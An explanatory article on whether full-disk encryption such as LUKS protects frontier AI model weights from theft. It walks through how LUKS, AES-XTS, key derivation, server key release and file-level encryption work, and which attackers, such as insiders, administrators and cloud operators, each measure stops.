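# Does full-disk encryption protect frontier model weights from theft?

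## Model weights, disk encryption and the question

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on a storage drive so that nobody can read it without a secret key. Organisations use it mainly to protect data on lost or stolen computers. Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The question is whether full-disk encryption would keep a thief from taking the weights.

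Full-disk encryption makes frontier model weights unusable to someone who steals a locked drive from a data centre or copies its raw contents. But a server that answers users' requests has already unlocked its drive and loaded the weights into memory in readable form. A hacker who takes over that server, or an employee with permission to work on it, can read the weights much as the model's own software does.

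### What the thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by (and some that it adds). Training repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions are good. After that they stay fixed, and the developer stores them in files like any other data.

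Model weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. A rival who wants to rebuild such a model needs the computing power, the training data and the developer's research. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's multiplications, and enough hardware to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

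RAND considers a model's architecture harder to keep secret than its weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many more employees need to know it. A thief who copies the weights also escapes the developer's supervision, because usage monitoring, outside filters and account bans run on the developer's own systems.

Open-weight releases show that a user needs little besides the weights to run a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on the sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026. People with the right hardware can now run it on their own machines. The comparison with theft is imperfect, since a company that releases a model on purpose normally explains the architecture too. Guarding a particular copy is pointless once the weights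 are public, so theft is only a concern for models whose developers keep the weights closed.

People also talk about encrypting weights in particular because weights are a single digital object that can be secured as a unit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which is spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

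### How large the weights are

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the number of bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each take 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). At two bytes each they take 2 TB. Two bytes keep more precision but use more memory, and developers use both formats. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists its V4-Flash-Base model at 284 billion parameters in a mostly one-byte format, which comes to roughly 0.3 TB.

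Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters at two bytes each, which should make 1.63 TB. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) gives about 1.5 TB, which agrees if counted in binary terabytes of 2^40 bytes. The model uses only about 42 billion parameters for any one token, but all 816 billion must be in memory while it runs, so a thief could find the complete weights in memory. At the upper end, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.8 TB at one byte each (Kimi, 2026).

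These are all open models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, gives the size of the largest models in general as hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

One or two pocket-sized drives can hold any of these sets of weights. Sending 2 TB over a network takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and nearly four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender, because large copies are easier to notice and block, but disk encryption adds nothing to that advantage.

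### Locked drives and running machines

Encryption uses a key, a string of random bits, to turn readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like random noise. Anyone who has the key can decrypt the data. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, encrypts disks by default with a cipher called AES and a 256-bit key, according to *Full Disk Encryption (FDE)*, a documentation page from the security-focused Linux project Kicksecure. A key of that length has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to guess the right one. The passphrase a person chooses and types is often much easier to guess.

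LUKS (Linux Unified Key Setup), the standard format for encrypted drives on Linux, encrypts data with a random volume key, which the program cryptsetup generates when someone sets up the volume. The passphrase only unlocks a stored copy of that key, after a calculation designed to slow down guessing. In their FAQ, cryptsetup's maintainers warn users that the passphrase and the volume key are separate.

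What happens after the drive is unlocked matters more for model weights. *Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Sexton, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the sequence for a computer with an encrypted boot drive. Before the operating system starts, a small program asks the user to authenticate, for example with a password. If that succeeds, the encryption software decrypts the operating system as it loads. After that, whenever a program opens a file, the software decrypts the necessary sectors of the drive (a sector is the smallest piece a drive can read, often 512 bytes) and gives the program plaintext. When a program saves a file, the software encrypts it before it is written to the drive. The process is invisible to users and programs, apart from a slight delay with very large files.

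This convenience also limits the protection. A program that serves a model, a backup tool and a thief's copying tool all read the file through the operating system, and any of them with permission to read it receives the same plaintext. A copy sent to another machine normally leaves in decrypted form, so it has to be protected at the destination. According to Scarfone and colleagues, once the device has booted, "FDE provides no protection", and the operating system has to protect the data. In their comparison of methods, full-disk encryption mitigates the loss or theft of a device but not malware or insiders.

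Drives with built-in encryption keep the key out of the computer's memory, where malware might find it, but they still deliver plaintext to the operating system. A separate encrypted data volume can stay locked after the computer has started, and malware can't read its contents until someone unlocks it. A server has to unlock the volume to load a model's weights, so this only helps with models that nobody is using.

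Scarfone and colleagues wrote about laptops and memory sticks and left servers out of their scope. The mechanism is the same on a server, but the limit is, if anything, more serious there, because servers are almost always on, while laptops are off much of the time.

Security specialists usually divide data into three states. TechTarget's *What is data in use?* defines data at rest as data that nobody is currently accessing, data in transit (or in motion) as data moving within or between computer systems, and data in use as data that an application is processing. Disk encryption applies to data at rest, but definitions of that state differ. Kicksecure counts the data on an encrypted computer as at rest only when the computer is off. By TechTarget's definition, a weight file that no program is reading is at rest even on a running server, although any program with the right permission could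 open it a second later. Kicksecure's stricter definition is the better guide to what encryption protects. A customer who reads "encrypted at rest" in a company's security documents can't tell which definition the company is using.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that model weights cannot, for now, stay encrypted while the model runs. The multiplications need the actual values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on ciphertext, is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that large models require. So some part of the machine has to hold the weights in plaintext. Confidential computing is meant to make that part as small as possible, using hardware that isolates a region of memory from the rest of the machine.

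### Who the thief might be

Judging whether a defence works requires a threat model, which describes the attacker: what they are after, what access they start with and what they can do. For storage encryption, Scarfone and colleagues take the main threat to be a stranger with a lost or stolen device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, designing for AI models in the cloud, assume an attacker who completely controls the storage holding the encrypted weights and every machine involved, except for the isolated hardware region. Disk encryption can work very well against the stranger but do nothing to stop the attacker who controls the machine.

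RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Whether disk encryption helps depends less on the method than on the position the attacker reaches, and five positions cover most cases.

- Someone with the disk or a copy of it. This attacker has stolen a drive, found a discarded one, or copied ciphertext out of cloud storage, and has no key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count the loss of encrypted weights as a security problem, because the attacker can keep them for years and wait until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.
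- Someone with administrator rights on the running server. This is often a hacker who has never been near the building. The volume is unlocked, and on an ordinary server an administrator can read both the files and the memory. The maintainers of cryptsetup add a complication: if a company clones an encrypted volume onto several machines, all the clones share one volume key, so an administrator on any machine where the volume is unlocked can decrypt the others too.
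- Someone with physical access to the running server, such as a technician or an intruder in the data centre. The difference from a disk thief is that the machine is on, with the weights in its memory.
- An authorised insider, meaning an employee or contractor whose job includes access to the weights. Insiders don't have to break anything. An outsider can also acquire one, through a bribe, through extortion or by getting an accomplice hired. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
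- The cloud operator. Developers often rent servers, and the company that owns the servers controls the hardware and some of the software underneath the developer's own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include a provider's staff here, as well as anyone who has broken into the provider.

Real attackers move between these positions. A hacker who tricks an engineer into revealing a password starts with an insider's access and may work up to administrator rights. An intruder who unplugs a server to steal it may end up with only a locked disk.

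### What the evidence can show

Some of the answer comes from reasoning about how the systems work. If the operating system decrypts a file for every program with permission to read it, a thief who runs such a program gets plaintext, and no experiment is needed to establish that. This kind of reasoning is less reliable for showing that a system is safe, since a sound design can still have bugs in its implementation.

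In experiments, researchers attack real equipment and report what they recovered. A successful attack proves that the method works on that equipment, but doesn't show whether or how often thieves use it. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because another team with more money or a better idea might succeed.

Expert assessment fills some of the gaps. For its study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists, and combined their views into rough scores for how feasible each attack is for different kinds of attacker. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They disagreed a good deal about physical access, human spies and the most capable states, which are also the cases with the least public evidence.

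Developers and cloud providers also report on their own security. They know far more about it than outsiders do, but they have reasons to look competent and to keep the details private, so their reports are more credible when someone independent has checked them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that outsiders have trouble verifying a cloud provider's promise that its own staff cannot reach customers' data, though they point to a third-party review of Amazon's system.

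Finally, a confirmed leak proves that a theft can happen, and sometimes how. Any count of known weight thefts is only a minimum, though, and finding none proves very little. According to RAND, the most persistent attackers usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

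## How LUKS protects a disk that is locked

A thief who takes a switched-off drive from a server gets the weights as ciphertext, along with a short readable header that describes how the owner encrypted them. On Linux, the header usually follows the LUKS format. To read the weights, the thief must recover the volume key from that header.

Linux users used to lose access to their own disks when they forgot a command option or upgraded to software that set up keys differently (Fruhwirth, 2018, *LUKS1 On-Disk Format Specification*). LUKS avoids this by storing the settings on the disk. Clemens Fruhwirth, who designed LUKS, published the first specification in 2005. Milan Brož, who maintains cryptsetup, wrote the specification for the second version, which keeps most of the original design and changes the outdated parts (Brož, 2022, *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification*).

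An encrypted volume starts with the header, followed by the keyslots and then the data. LUKS2 keeps two copies of the header, because partitioning tools that don't recognise LUKS sometimes overwrite the start of a volume. It keeps only one copy of the keyslots, because the owner would also have to destroy any second copy when withdrawing a passphrase. The header and keyslots together take up 16 MB by default, according to cryptsetup's FAQ. Anyone with the disk can read the settings, including the name of the cipher, so a LUKS disk is easy to recognise as encrypted.

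### Unlocking, step by step

When someone types a passphrase, cryptsetup does the following.

1. It reads the cost settings of one keyslot from the header, together with that keyslot's salt, which is 32 random bytes.
2. It puts the passphrase, the salt and the cost settings through the key-derivation function. The output is a key that fits only this keyslot.
3. It decrypts the keyslot with that key. Inside is the volume key, split into 4,000 pieces called stripes.
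4. It merges the stripes into a candidate for the volume key.
5. It hashes the candidate with a second salt and compares the result with a digest in the header. If they match, the candidate is the volume key. If they differ, cryptsetup rejects the passphrase.

A volume with several passphrases has several keyslots, and cryptsetup may have to try each of them. Once cryptsetup has the volume key, it passes the key to dm-crypt, the part of the Linux kernel that decrypts each sector when a program reads it.

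A wrong passphrase produces a wrong key in step 2, which decrypts the keyslot to noise in step 3, and the noise fails the comparison in step 5. The disk holds neither the passphrase nor a hash of it, but a thief with a copy of the disk can repeat the five steps with as many guesses as they like. Brož designed LUKS2 for ordinary storage devices without any trusted component, so no chip counts wrong guesses and locks the thief out.

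The digest in step 5 has a known flaw. LUKS computes it with PBKDF2, an older key-derivation function that pads short inputs with zeros, so two keys that differ only in the zeros at the end get the same digest. In the release notes for version 2.8.7 (July 2026), cryptsetup's developers explain that the flaw can't expose any data. It could have corrupted data in some unusual cases of re-encryption, and the program now also checks the key's length. The developers expect to replace the digest eventually, but older software won't be able to open the new format.

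### Why there are two layers of key

LUKS lets an owner change the passphrase without re-encrypting the data. cryptsetup recovers the volume key with the old passphrase, encrypts it again under the new one and writes about 256 KB. cryptsetup also offers a simpler "plain" mode, which its maintainers recommend only to experts. Plain mode derives one key from the passphrase and encrypts the data with it directly, so changing the passphrase means setting up a second encrypted volume and copying everything over, which can be 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model.

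Several people can also open the same volume with different passphrases, up to eight in LUKS1 and 32 in LUKS2. An administrator can give one to an operator, keep another in a safe for emergencies, and later delete the operator's without affecting the other. Adding a passphrase requires an existing one or the volume key, so someone who has only the disk can't add their own.

Overwriting the header and keyslots quickly destroys even a 2 TB volume, because nobody can decrypt the ciphertext that remains. This can also happen by accident. The cryptsetup maintainers write that by far the most questions on their mailing list come from people who have damaged the start of a LUKS volume, and that the data is usually unrecoverable.

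Changing a passphrase does not change the volume key, which is a drawback for security. Someone who has copied the volume key, 64 bytes in the usual configuration, no longer needs a passphrase. Brož notes that the key's digest can stay in the header even after the owner has removed a keyslot, so someone with a copy of the key can still confirm that it is valid and open the volume.

### PBKDF2 and Argon2

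Entropy, measured in bits, describes how hard a passphrase is to guess, and each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. cryptsetup's maintainers estimate that English text has about one bit of entropy per character, while a random lowercase letter has 4.7. A key-derivation function makes each guess slower but can't add entropy to a weak passphrase. To guess a passphrase with n bits of entropy, an attacker may have to run this deliberately slow calculation up to 2^n times.

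LUKS1 uses PBKDF2, which hashes the passphrase with a salt, hashes the result with the passphrase again, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. One of Brož's example headers has a PBKDF2 keyslot with 1,774,240 rounds. Without the salt, an attacker could compute the keys for a dictionary of likely passphrases in advance and try them on every disk they obtained, since people reuse passwords. A different random salt in every keyslot means the attacker has to redo the computation for each one, even though the salt is not secret.

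PBKDF2 needs very little memory, a weakness that became more serious as graphics cards improved. A graphics card is roughly a large collection of small processors, each with a small amount of fast memory, and by the maintainers' estimate it can try passphrases a thousand times faster or more. Argon2, which LUKS2 uses, was a response to this. It fills a large area of memory with values that depend on each other and passes over that area several times. An attacker who uses less memory has to keep recomputing the missing values, which is far slower. A card whose processors have around 100 KB each is then of little use, and the attacker has to fall back on ordinary processors with plenty of main memory.

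Argon2i, a variant of Argon2, reads memory in an order that doesn't depend on the passphrase, so observing the order reveals nothing about the passphrase. Another variant, Argon2id, starts that way and then switches to an order that does depend on the passphrase, which makes it harder for an attacker to take shortcuts. The built-in defaults that Stieger (2021) copied into an openSUSE bug report still included Argon2i. The code change *Switch to Argon2id as default PBKDF for LUKS2* made Argon2id the default in cryptsetup and raised the minimum memory that the program chooses on its own to 64 MiB (a MiB is 2^20 bytes). The table gives the settings from Stieger's copy and from cryptsetup's manual of July 2026.

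| | LUKS1 | LUKS2 (now the default format) |
|---|---|---|
| Key-derivation function | PBKDF2 | Argon2id, with Argon2i and PBKDF2 as alternatives |
| Time per passphrase | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Memory per passphrase | Very little | 64 MiB to 1 GiB, or up to 4 GiB by hand |
| Minimum rounds | 1,000 | 4 |
| Parallel threads | Not adjustable | Up to 4 |

The two seconds are measured on the computer where the owner sets the passphrase. cryptsetup runs a short benchmark there and picks settings that take about that long, so a slower computer gets weaker settings. One maintainer found that a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, got about 15 times fewer rounds than a regular PC. The settings are stored in the header, so an old volume keeps them after a software update until the owner converts the keyslot or sets the passphrase again.

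LUKS doesn't demand much more memory partly because many small Linux devices don't have it. The FAQ therefore calls the Argon2 standard's recommendation of 6 GiB for disk encryption "a bit insane". The manual gives another reason for the caps. Requiring more resources per guess makes it harder to try every possible combination of characters, but it hardly helps if the passphrase is in a dictionary, because a dictionary is short enough to work through anyway.

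A passphrase with more than about 80 bits of entropy would be safe even if LUKS hashed it only once with an ordinary hash function. LUKS also accepts a file of random bytes instead of a passphrase, which better suits a server that has to start unattended. With such a file, the choice between PBKDF2 and Argon2 hardly matters, and security depends on where the file is stored.

### Splitting the key so that it can be destroyed

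Changing a passphrase helps only if the old keyslot is erased. Fruhwirth explains that hard drives make this difficult. When a sector starts to wear out, the drive's firmware copies its contents to a reserve area and uses the new location instead. The operating system can no longer reach the worn sector to overwrite it, and a volume key is small enough to fit in a single sector.

Fruhwirth's answer is the anti-forensic splitter, which inflates the key so that it covers many sectors. Let V be the volume key, n the number of stripes (4,000 in LUKS), H a hash function, and ⊕ the operation xor, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. cryptsetup picks the first n − 1 stripes, s(1) to s(n−1), at random. It then computes a running value d and from it the last stripe:

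d(0) = 0

d(k) = H(d(k−1) ⊕ s(k)), for k = 1 to n − 1

s(n) = d(n−1) ⊕ V

To recover the key, LUKS recomputes d(n−1) from the random stripes and takes V = d(n−1) ⊕ s(n). This works because XORing a value twice with the same string returns the original value.

Recovering V requires every stripe. If even one of the random stripes is missing, all later values of d change, and the last stripe alone is V masked by an unknown random-looking string. Splitting turns a 64-byte key into 256,000 bytes, or 500 sectors of 512 bytes. The old key survives an overwrite only if leftover copies of all 500 sectors exist somewhere, and Fruhwirth points out that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of sectors. According to the FAQ, changing four to six bits at random places in a keyslot is enough to make it unrecoverable.

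After splitting the key, cryptsetup encrypts the stripes under another key, which it derived from the passphrase. This encryption keeps the split key secret, since anyone with all the unencrypted stripes can merge them.

The splitter suited the magnetic drives of 2005, but a server that has to load terabytes of weights quickly would probably use solid-state drives, which never overwrite data in place. They write the new version to fresh memory cells and erase the old ones later. According to the FAQ, a 240 GB drive has about 16 GB of spare space where old sectors can remain, so a complete keyslot can easily survive there. Brož writes in the LUKS2 specification that the splitter is no longer very effective on modern storage and remains mainly for compatibility.

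An old keyslot left in a drive's spare area is useless without the old passphrase, so a stranger who steals the drive gains nothing from it. A former employee who remembers the passphrase might be able to use it if they can get hold of the drive and read its spare area. LUKS allows an owner who worries about this to keep the header and keyslots on a separate device. A thief who takes only the data drive would then also have no keyslots to test passphrases against and would have to guess the volume key itself.

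### AES-XTS, the encryption of the data

With the volume key, dm-crypt can decrypt the data. AES handles 16 bytes at a time, so the software needs a rule for applying it to a whole sector of 512 or 4,096 bytes, and the default rule in LUKS is a mode called XTS. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define it for block number j of sector number N, where P is the plaintext of the block and C its ciphertext:

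T = E(K2, N) · α^j

C = E(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E(K, X) means X encrypted with AES under the key K. The volume key contains two keys, K1 for encrypting the data and K2 for encrypting the sector number, so it has 512 bits when the cipher is AES with 256-bit keys. T, called the tweak, is a string that depends on the position of the block. Multiplying by α shifts the 128 bits of T one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, flips four fixed bits of the result. So each sector takes only one extra AES calculation, and the tweak for each following block takes one more multiplication by α. To decrypt, the software computes P = D(K1, C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D is AES decryption.

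The tweak hides repeated data. AES alone always encrypts the same 16 bytes to the same ciphertext under a given key, so a long run of zeros in a weight file would appear as a run of identical blocks. XTS encrypts the same 16 bytes differently at each position on the disk. The system can decrypt each sector using only the key and the sector's number, so a program can read any part of a file without decrypting the rest.

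Someone who copies the encrypted disk twice can still see which blocks changed in between, because writing the same data to the same place produces the same ciphertext. This reveals very little about finished weights, which nobody edits.

XTS gets slightly weaker as more data is encrypted under one key, because two blocks become more likely to have the same value of P ⊕ T. The chance of such a match is roughly the square of the number of blocks divided by 2^128. A 2 TB set of weights has 1.25 × 10^11 blocks, so the chance is about one in 2 × 10^16. A match wouldn't reveal the weights, but it would help an attacker who can both get chosen data written to the volume and alter the ciphertext, because they could change the second block to a value they want. In early 2025 a draft revision of the XTS standard proposed a limit of between 1 and 256 TiB per key (a TiB is 2^40 bytes). Brož and Sedláček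 don't reject the limit, but they note that it adds no security when the attacker has stolen a device and can't modify its contents.

### Tampering

XTS output is the same length as its input, which leaves no room for a check value that would reveal a change. If an attacker alters one block of ciphertext, it decrypts to 16 bytes of noise, and dm-crypt returns the noise as if it were data. In a file with two bytes per weight, that garbles eight weights. An attacker could also put back an older version of a block, which would decrypt normally. Neither attack helps them read the data. A developer who worries about sabotage of the weights needs a separate check, such as a signed hash of the file.

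LUKS2 has an optional integrity mode that addresses part of this. For each sector, the software stores an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute, and it reports an error if the tag and sector don't match. An older sector would still pass if its older tag were restored with it, because the pair was once valid. The tags take up space, and the standard method writes everything twice so that a power failure can't leave a sector and its tag mismatched. The release notes for cryptsetup 2.8.0 describe a faster method for some enterprise drives, which can store, for example, 64 extra bytes next to each 4,096-byte sector. The developers still label the whole integrity mode experimental, including in the July 2026 manual.

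The header is open to tampering too. It has a checksum, but Brož intends that to catch accidental damage. Someone with physical access can change the encryption settings or replace the whole header. According to its release notes, cryptsetup 2.8.1 fixed one such weakness by refusing to open a LUKS2 volume that has an unencrypted keyslot. cryptsetup can't create such a keyslot, but other software can. An attacker who planted one would know the volume key, and so could read anything the machine later wrote to the volume. Tampering matters if the owner will open the volume again, either because the attacker can return the drive or because the volume is a file in cloud storage. It doesn't give a thief the weights on a drive they have already stolen.

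### The threat model and its limits

According to Brož, LUKS2's primary goal is to keep the user's data confidential, and its secondary goal is to keep the header usable after accidental damage. Brož and Sedláček describe the usual threat model for this kind of encryption as a stolen device, where the attacker sees the ciphertext at a single moment. They cite the industry specification for self-encrypting drives, which is meant to protect data "once it leaves the owner's control" and the power is off. The model assumes that owners notice when they lose control of a device, which they don't always. Brož and Sedláček think a realistic model should include attackers who return repeatedly and modify the ciphertext, partly because people now store encrypted disk images in the cloud.

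Within the stolen-device model, the protection is very strong, and the documented exceptions come from outside the cipher. The most important one for weights is a machine with the volume open, because the Linux kernel then holds the volume key in memory. Closing or suspending the volume wipes the key, and suspending it also blocks every program that tries to read the data, according to cryptsetup's main manual page. Until version 2.8.7, however, a copy of the key could in some situations stay in memory after the owner suspended the volume. On an open LUKS1 volume, an administrator can get the key from the system, and the FAQ recommends this as a rescue method for people who have damaged their header. LUKS2 keeps the key in a more protected part of the kernel. The FAQ says there is probably a way to extract it from there too, but that the difficulty is unknown.

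The second exception is a weak passphrase. The maintainers recommend more than 65 bits of entropy for both versions of LUKS, which 14 random lowercase letters provide. They describe Argon2 as only a gradual improvement for bad passphrases.

The third is easy to overlook. cryptsetup can save a copy of the header and keyslots to a file, and its maintainers urge users to do so because without one, a damaged header makes the data unrecoverable. According to cryptsetup's manual page for this function, anyone with that copy and a passphrase that was valid when it was made can decrypt the data, even if the owner has since changed or removed the passphrase. Every sector-by-sector backup of the disk also contains such a copy. The header and keyslots take up 16 MB by default, so someone could steal them far less conspicuously than 2 TB of weights, then wait for a chance to get the encrypted data.

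An owner who suspects this has to change the volume key, which means re-encrypting all the data. LUKS2 can do that while the volume is in use. Re-encryption doesn't protect copies that were already taken, because an old image of the whole disk includes the old keyslots and ciphertext, and the old passphrase will still open it.

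## What changes when a server loads the weights

To use a model's weights, a server has to unlock the volume, read the files into memory and copy the weights to its accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic). The weights stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model runs.

### From the drive to the accelerator

On an ordinary Linux server with LUKS, loading a model goes like this.

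1. The server obtains a passphrase or another secret, and cryptsetup uses it to recover the volume key.
2. dm-crypt receives the volume key and keeps it in kernel memory, the part of memory reserved for the core of the operating system, until someone closes the volume.
3. The operating system mounts the file system on the volume, so that programs can open its files by name.
4. The program that runs the model opens the weight files. The drive delivers ciphertext, dm-crypt decrypts it, and plaintext arrives in the server's main memory (host memory).
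5. The program copies the weights from host memory to accelerator memory.
6. For each token, the accelerators use the weights in their own memory, without going back to the drive.

The Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, has 80 GB of memory, so 2 TB of weights need at least 25 of them, usually spread across several servers. Someone who could read one accelerator's memory would get only part of the model. But a developer with many users runs many copies of the model, and each group of servers holds a complete one.

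Host memory can keep a copy of the weights too. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory so that it doesn't have to fetch them from the drive again. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) reports loading Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 66 GB of weights, in 21 seconds on a server that stored its files on a mechanical hard drive. Such drives read a few hundred megabytes per second at best, so most of the data was probably already in memory from an earlier run. On an encrypted volume, this copy would be plaintext, because dm-crypt decrypts the data before Linux stores it in memory.

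An administrator could close the volume once the model has loaded. That would stop people from opening the weight files, but the weights would remain unencrypted in accelerator memory, and the server would need the key again at the next restart.

### Why some copies are readable

When someone opens a LUKS volume, Linux shows it as two drives, one real and one virtual. The real drive contains ciphertext. The file system sits on the virtual drive, and dm-crypt decrypts whatever a program reads from it.

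While the model is running and the volume is open, copying a weight file by name produces plaintext, but copying the physical drive sector by sector still produces ciphertext. A nightly backup program that copies files therefore makes a plaintext backup unless it encrypts the backup itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can undo the protection of a model's weights.

In the cloud, protection also depends on which layer encrypts the drive. When providers encrypt the virtual drives they rent out, they usually do it outside the customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), so even a raw copy of the drive made inside that machine is plaintext. If the customer runs LUKS inside the virtual machine instead, the provider's copies of the drive contain only ciphertext. A snapshot (a saved copy of a whole drive) of a provider-encrypted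 drive stays encrypted in storage, but anyone whose account has permission to attach it to a new machine and use its key can read it there.

### How an unattended server gets its key

Servers restart after updates, crashes and power cuts, often with nobody there to type a passphrase. The simplest fix is to keep a key file on a second, unencrypted drive in the same server, but a thief who takes the whole server then gets the key too. Most other arrangements release the key only under certain conditions.

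One such place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server. During start-up, the server records a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes in the chip. The chip decrypts the secret for the volume only if these hashes match the values the owner chose earlier. The volume therefore stays locked if a thief moves the drive to another computer or if someone has modified the start-up software. If a thief steals the whole server and switches it on, however, the volume unlocks itself. The weights are then behind the operating system's login, and the thief needs a flaw in the running software or a way to read its memory. Owners can also require a PIN, but then somebody has to type it each time the server starts.

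Another option is to keep part of the secret on a different machine. Tang, an open-source program, runs on a server inside the data centre's network, and other servers can unlock their volumes only while they can reach it. If someone steals a server and switches it on outside that network, the volume stays locked. Tang doesn't check which machine is making the request, though, so an attacker with a stolen drive and a connection to the internal network could unlock the volume.

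Cloud customers usually rely on a key management service, which holds a master key that never leaves it. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, has the service encrypt the data key with the master key, and stores the encrypted data key next to the weights. When a server starts, it sends the encrypted data key to the service along with proof of its own identity. The service checks its policy, decrypts the data key and sends it back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a person then needs permission under the service's policy, rather than knowledge of a key, to decrypt the weights.

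This lets the developer withdraw a server's permission without re-encrypting anything, and log every request. But an attacker who can change the policy doesn't need to steal the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its keys with the same cloud provider. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the weights, see which key protects them, and change the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. The attacker can do this without breaking the cipher, accessing the server that runs the model, or exploiting a flaw in the key management service.

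The developer could run its own key service on a machine outside the cloud account. An attacker who hijacked the account could then no longer change the policy, but key requests would have to travel over an outside network, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a secure key service hard to build. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights. That would suit a model that a few servers load once and run for weeks, but it would be much less practical for a popular product that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

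A policy can also require attestation, a hardware-signed statement that identifies the code a machine is running. The service checks the statement and encrypts the data key so that only that code can read it, which prevents an intruder from getting the key using a different program. But an attacker who can edit the policy could remove this requirement too, so attestation protects the weights only if changing the policy requires more than one person.

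### Disk encryption against each attacker

The table lists the attackers from the threat model and two more whose access depends on how a server gets its key: a thief with a whole server and an attacker who controls the developer's cloud account. The entries are for an ordinary server without hardware-isolated memory.

| Attacker's position | What disk encryption does | What the attacker still needs |
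|---|---|---|
| Has a drive or a raw copy of it | Leaves only ciphertext | The volume key, or a passphrase and the header |
| Has a whole server, switched off | Works if the key comes over the network; helps much less if a chip in the server supplies it | Access to the internal network, or a way past the login |
| Is an administrator on the running server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Has physical access to the running server | Protects a drive that the attacker pulls out, but not the memory | A way to read the memory |
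| Is an insider with permission to read the weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| Operates the cloud servers | Protects drives and snapshots if only the customer has the key, but not the memory | A way to read the customer's memory |
| Controls the developer's cloud account | Nothing, if the account can change who may use the key | Nothing |

"Nothing" in the last column refers only to reading the weights. The attacker still has to move terabytes out of the building or the network without anyone noticing.

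### Encrypting the files instead of the volume

A developer can also encrypt the weight files themselves. Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to do this by extending Safetensors, one of the most widely used formats for model weights. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number format and position of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). The weights follow as raw numbers. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs.

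CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own random key, encrypts those keys with a master key, and stores them in the file header. The header also contains a policy and a digital signature that makes changes to the header detectable. To load a model, the software verifies the signature and checks the policy, for example whether it is running on an approved machine. It then gets the master key, either from a local file or from a remote service that checks the policy again. It decrypts each tensor the first time the model needs it and keeps the plaintext in memory.

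Someone who copies a separately encrypted weight file out of an open volume gets ciphertext. This helps protect the weights from backup systems, storage administrators and engineers who handle files but don't need to read them, and the file stays encrypted when it moves to another machine. CryptoTensors can also use AES-GCM, an encryption mode that detects changes to the data, which LUKS doesn't do by default.

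Volume encryption is better than CryptoTensors at hiding what kind of model is on a drive. CryptoTensors leaves the file's header readable so that existing software can locate the tensors, and the tensors' names and shapes reveal a lot about the model's architecture. LUKS hides the header from someone who has only the drive. A developer who cares about both kinds of thief can combine the two methods.

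Neither full-disk encryption nor file encryption helps once the weights are in memory. Zhu and colleagues assume a thief who has the whole file but no keys, and they don't analyze the security of the key service. An administrator on the running server has a much stronger position than that thief, and may be able to read the plaintext weights in memory or request the master key with the server's identity.

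Encryption mostly affects loading time. With Transformers, a library for running models, Qwen3-32B took 21 seconds to load from ordinary files and 108 seconds from encrypted ones. With vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, the times were 8 and 112 seconds. Generation speed was practically unchanged, at about 10 tokens per second in Transformers and 43 in vLLM, because the accelerators work with plaintext either way.

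Much of the delay comes from the prototype. When Zhu and colleagues timed a single tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took about 14% of the loading time, and copying data within memory took most of the rest. At the decryption speed they measured, 2 TB would take about six minutes to decrypt. If the files were already in memory, the plaintext loading times are also shorter than they would be from a drive, so the relative difference would be smaller with a slow drive.

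Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only part of a model to make encryption faster. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5% to the time needed to save it. They say this gives strong confidentiality with little overhead, but they measured only time and memory, not how much a thief could do with the other nine tenths. Partial encryption may make sense for a company that has adapted a public model and wants to hide its changes. For a frontier model, whose weights are all secret, it would leave most of them unencrypted.

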